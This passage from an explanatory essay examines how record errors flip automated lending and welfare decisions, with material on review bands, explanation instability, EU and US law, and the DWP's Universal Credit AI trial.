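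Self-employed applicants need a wider band because their income errors are larger and more common. If errors are twice as large and occur in a quarter of records, a band of ±0.16 contains 79% of the flips, and staff would find one flip in every 13 files instead of one in every 63. However, the wider band means self-employed people have to send in documents more often.

A band also misses large errors. Another person's late payment raises the approved applicant's z by 0.5, to −0.92, far outside every band in the table. If applicants are evenly spread over that range, a band of ±0.08 contains only about 16% of the refusals that such a payment wrongly causes. The lender can use a different trigger to catch these refusals. The software removes one late payment from each refused record and scores it again, and staff check the credit file if the result is an approval. A tree-based model needs this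 kind of trigger for every field, because its margins can be misleading.

### Reviewers who defer to the score

Reviewing a file in the band corrects the decision only if the reviewer finds the error. A reviewer who rereads the record sees the same wrong income that the model used, so the review needs a payslip or another outside source. A band of ±0.08 contains 79% of the flips, but if reviewers find only half of the errors, they correct about 40% of the flips.

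Reviewers may also go along with the score because it looks authoritative or because disagreeing takes longer. If they confirm 99% of refusals, the lender can't tell from that figure whether the model is right or the reviewers are deferring to it. The lender can find out by planting known errors in some files and counting how many the reviewers catch. Hiding the score from half of the reviewers would show how much it influences them.

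### Errors that never flip

Some wrong decisions are stable and can last for years. Carer's Allowance, a British benefit for people who look after someone with a disability, has an earnings limit, and for ten years the official guidance on how to average fluctuating earnings was wrong. According to Benefits and Work's *DWP continues to persecute carers even as it begins overpayments review*, the government will review more than 200,000 overpayment cases from between April 2015 and September 2025. It expects about 25,000 people to have their debts reduced or cancelled, or to get money back.

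A tester who changed a carer's earnings by a few pounds and applied the guidance again would usually have got the same wrong answer. To find mistakes like this, an organisation has to take a random sample of cases, including those far from any threshold, and have someone decide them from scratch using the documents and the law.

### How the harms differ

The harm from a wrongful refusal depends on the person's alternatives. A refused borrower may find another lender, but someone refused a benefit may have no other income. Delay alone can also do harm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained about 1,000 pages of records on a trial that uses AI to assess requests for certain treatments in Medicare, the American health programme mainly for older people. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread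 delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. The records do not measure how many refusals came from errors in the data.

A wrongful approval can harm the person as well as the organisation, by leaving them in debt. A borrower may struggle to repay a loan they should not have been given, and a claimant may have to return years of benefit payments because of somebody else's mistake.

A wrongful investigation may do serious damage even if the claimant keeps the benefit. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose benefit claim Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) repeatedly reviewed, although it knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. The department is supposed to leave six months between reviews, but twice started a new one sooner. An independent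 examiner upheld two of her complaints, and the department apologised. Another claimant might have spent an afternoon sending in documents and forgotten about it, so the average harm per review is a poor guide to the worst cases.

The same flip rate also means different things in different systems. Take 1,000 people and a flip rate of 1%, with five flips in each direction:

| System | Flips that harm the person | As a share of the group concerned |
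|---|---|---|
| Lender that approves 700 | 5 lost approvals | 0.7% of rightful approvals |
| Lender that refuses 300 | 5 unwarranted approvals | 1.7% of rightful refusals |
| Welfare office that investigates 100 | 5 unwarranted investigations | 5% of all investigations |

An organisation therefore needs a separate limit on the flip rate for each direction, rather than one limit for all three. Each limit should depend on how bad that mistake is, whether anyone can undo it, and how many people it could affect.

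A tester who reports flips by group also has to choose what to count. Amsterdam faced this choice when it built a model to select welfare applications for investigation, as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains. The model's first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. But among the people it flagged, the flag was wrong more often for the Dutch, at 39.6% against 33.3%. The city chose to equalise the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Whichever measure the tester chooses, the report should give both figures for each group.

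### Advice based on a guessed value

Lenders often tell refused applicants what they could change, such as earning more or paying off a debt. Researchers use the term "counterfactual explanation" for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. If the applicant's record is missing a value, the lender has to guess that value to work out the change.

Suppose someone earns €2,300 a month, pays €500 on debts and leaves blank how long they have been in their job. The lender fills in 36 months, gets a probability of 0.206 and refuses the loan. Based on its formula, it advises that another €60 a month would be enough. The applicant gets that raise and applies again, now giving the true figure of 12 months. The probability rises to 0.220, and the lender refuses again. With 12 months in the job, the applicant needed a raise of just over €240 a month, about four times what the lender had advised.

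Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, measured how often this happens. They trained small neural networks on four datasets, about wine, diabetes, concrete and a power station. They deleted one to three values from each test record, filled the gaps in three standard ways, and used ten methods to generate advice. Then they applied the advice to the true record. The table shows the median share of cases in which the advice worked.

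| Type of method | One value missing | Three values missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71% | 59% |
| Designed to be robust, for example to retraining | 86% | 70% |

Nearly all the methods found changes that worked for the filled-in record, so a lender that checked its advice only against its own data would notice nothing wrong. None of the datasets concerned credit. They had 4 to 11 fields, so three blanks were a large part of each record, and a lender with 50 fields might see fewer failures.

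Advice that holds for any length of employment is safer, but it would require this applicant to earn €340 more, which is more than someone who has been in their job for a while would need. Leofante and colleagues also found that more reliable methods generally required larger changes. It is better to get the missing value first. Some lenders' rules give no decision on an incomplete application, and Leofante and colleagues point out that advice on how to reverse a decision is then meaningless.

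### Unreliable reasons for a refusal

A blank field can also lead a lender to give a false reason for refusing a loan. When the software filled the approved applicant's blank job field with zero, the lender refused the loan and, based on the formula, would cite short employment as a cause. But the applicant had been in the job for two years, and the true reason was that the lender didn't know the start date. The sample refusal notice in Regulation B, the American rule on credit applications, lists length of employment and an incomplete application as separate reasons, and the lender should also distinguish between them.

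The reasons given for a decision can change even when the record is complete. Lenders often find these reasons with SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among the fields. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when two fields carry much the same information, as income and the debt ratio do, no method can rank every field, reflect each model accurately and still give the same order after retraining. In their example, a lender retrains a credit model 20 times with different random seeds, and SHAP ranks income first in about half of the runs and the debt ratio first in the others. Some part of the ranking was unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

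They conclude that the reason given on a refusal letter can be as random as a coin flip. This goes a little further than the proof, which covers a field's importance to the model overall, while a letter has to explain one person's score. The invented lender would also avoid the problem with random seeds, because its fitting method always finds the same weights. The warning is more serious for boosted trees. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models brought the share of reversals below 1%, but the lender then has to report some fields as tied.

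The main reason for a refusal also depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulate a refused applicant who has a recent serious late payment and is using 53% of their available credit. When this applicant is compared with a broad group who only just passed, the late payment explains most of the difference in score. When the comparison is with passing applicants who had similar late payments, credit use becomes the main reason, even though the record and the model are the same. If the record has a blank, a lender that uses a filled-in value to pick similar applicants may pick the wrong ones.

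A lender can test the reasons it gives for refusals the same way it tests its decisions, by introducing the errors from its error table into applicants' records and counting how often the main reason changes. Some applicants will still be refused, but for a different main reason.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, eligibility for essential benefits or job applications as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that arise in the system or its surroundings, including through people's interaction with it. This seems to cover a clerk's typing error. The article requires developers to declare a system's accuracy, but not its flip rate. It mentions adversarial examples, the deliberately misleading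 inputs used in worst-case tests, only as a security threat to address where appropriate. It does not mention perturbation tests for ordinary errors or set a pass mark.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment dated 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) moved the start date for credit, benefits and hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready (Council of the EU, 2026). The standards may eventually specify tests. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, already lists reports of robustness tests under imperfect conditions as a way to show compliance, but this is the institute's interpretation.

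EU data protection law already applies. In the case of OQ, the woman who disputed her SCHUFA entries, the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that computing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A credit agency therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by saying that its clients decide. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not meet this requirement. It suggested that telling her how much the result would have changed with different data might be enough. A perturbation test of one record shows this, though the court did not order anyone to run one.

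American law mainly regulates the accuracy of files and the reasons given for refusals. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit agencies to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", and to investigate disputes, usually within 30 days. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must say which agency supplied it. Under Regulation B, as Sudjianto and Burakov summarise it, a lender must give specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them, and the reasons must concern factors it actually scored. The official commentary allows lenders to identify these reasons by comparing the applicant either with applicants around the passing score or with all applicants, so the lender in their example could lawfully have a choice of reasons.

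The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on model risk leaves the choice of tests largely to the bank. The 2011 version came closer to recommending a perturbation test. For suitable models, it recommended sensitivity analysis, which checks how small changes in inputs affect the output.

| Rule | What it demands | Perturbation test required by name? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 (from December 2027) | Resilience to errors | No |
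| EU rulings on credit scores | Safeguards and an intelligible explanation | No |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Accurate files and investigation of disputes | No |
| Regulation B | Specific, true reasons for a refusal | No |
| US guidance on model risk (2026) | Testing suited to the model | No |

A lender could therefore follow all of these rules without knowing its flip rate. But without testing, it would have more trouble showing that its system is resilient to errors or that the reasons it gives are true.

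### The Universal Credit test

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people who are out of work or on a low income. In a Targeted Case Review, officials check whether a claimant is getting the right amount. They may find overpayment, underpayment or fraud, according to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* page. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the Department for Work and Pensions was testing an AI model to help choose which claims to review. The department says that staff will make all the decisions. Researchers warn that the model could put some claimants at a disadvantage.

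Little else about the model is public. In October, a member of parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals proved justified, and how the rates differed between groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no figures for any group. This is consistent with the test because a review is not a fraud investigation, although a review that goes badly could lead to one.

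The department has disclosed more about an older model, which scores requests for an advance on the first Universal Credit payment. Its public register entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a classifier that assesses each request before DWP pays any money. In a fairness assessment of the model, DWP argues that demanding evidence from everyone would delay payments to honest claimants. That is a reasonable argument for asking only some people for evidence, provided the model selects them better than chance and not because of mistakes in their records.

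Critics have focused on bias and secrecy. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* cites internal documents showing consistent, statistically significant differences in the Advances model, and disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and illness across that model and several pilot tools. The parliamentary committee that oversees public spending found that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. According to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, the department then promised to publish its analysis of bias. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes the committee's chair as saying that such tools would fail without public trust. However, the IMA, which protects EU citizens' rights in Britain, reports in *DWP’s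 fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it looked into possible discrimination by nationality and closed the matter in August without further action.

None of this is about stability, and no stability test of the new model appears to be public. The department could run one and publish only the flip rates for common errors, such as a rent change entered a month late, without revealing how the model works. The test should also alter the date of the last review. The woman in Bristol had repeated reviews that were closer together than the department's own rule allows. Nothing suggests that the model selected her, but a model that relied on a wrong date could lead to the same problem for others.

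The reviews are also poorly understood. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) published the first empirical study of them, *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, based on interviews with 22 claimants, which can reveal problems but not how common they are. They question whether the process can stay fair as it expands to millions of people.

### Are fragile decisions unfair?

If a typing error decides who gets a loan, the lender has treated two otherwise identical applicants differently for a reason that has nothing to do with either of them. On this view, a decision that such an error can change is arbitrary and therefore unfair, even if the model is accurate on average and treats groups alike.

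Deciding by chance can be fair, as when lots are drawn between two people with equally good claims and only one can succeed. Choosing by record errors is less fair, because some groups have more errors than others and nobody has agreed to be chosen this way. The same error can also affect many decisions about one person. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision by one organisation may wrong nobody, but becomes a serious moral problem when the same algorithm shuts a person out of many opportunities. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse about one good applicant in three million. If they all buy the same faulty credit file and use the same score, they will all refuse one in 20.

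Defenders of automated decisions reply, with good evidence, that people are inconsistent too. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2013), Maestas, Mullen and Strand used the roughly random assignment of American disability claims to examiners to estimate that about 23% of applicants were marginal cases, whose outcome could depend on which examiner got the file. In Britain, JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* takes the high success rate of appeals as proof that officials wrongly deny many people benefits. Amsterdam admitted that its staff's labels for suspicious applications were open to interpretation. Its human process was also biased, wrongly investigating women more often than men.

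The 23% is not directly comparable with a model's flip rate. It counts everyone who might get a different answer from the strictest examiner than from the most lenient, and two typical examiners would disagree less often. It is closer to the disagreement among many retrained models than to the effect of a wrong entry in a person's record. Successful appeals are also a selected group because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some appellants bring new evidence.

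Human inconsistency weakens the case for abandoning a model just because some of its decisions are fragile, since the staff who replaced it might do worse. But it doesn't excuse leaving those decisions as they are. A lender can score a hundred altered versions of each applicant's record in a second and find the applicants whose decisions are fragile. It could never test a human examiner this way, because the examiner would remember the file.

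A fairer comparison would give the same 200 files to the model and to two members of staff working separately, then give altered copies to the model and to two other members of staff. The staff might disagree more often on the original files but still handle the errors better. A staff member who reads that an applicant earns €577 a month and pays €500 of it towards debts may well ask whether the €577 is a weekly wage.
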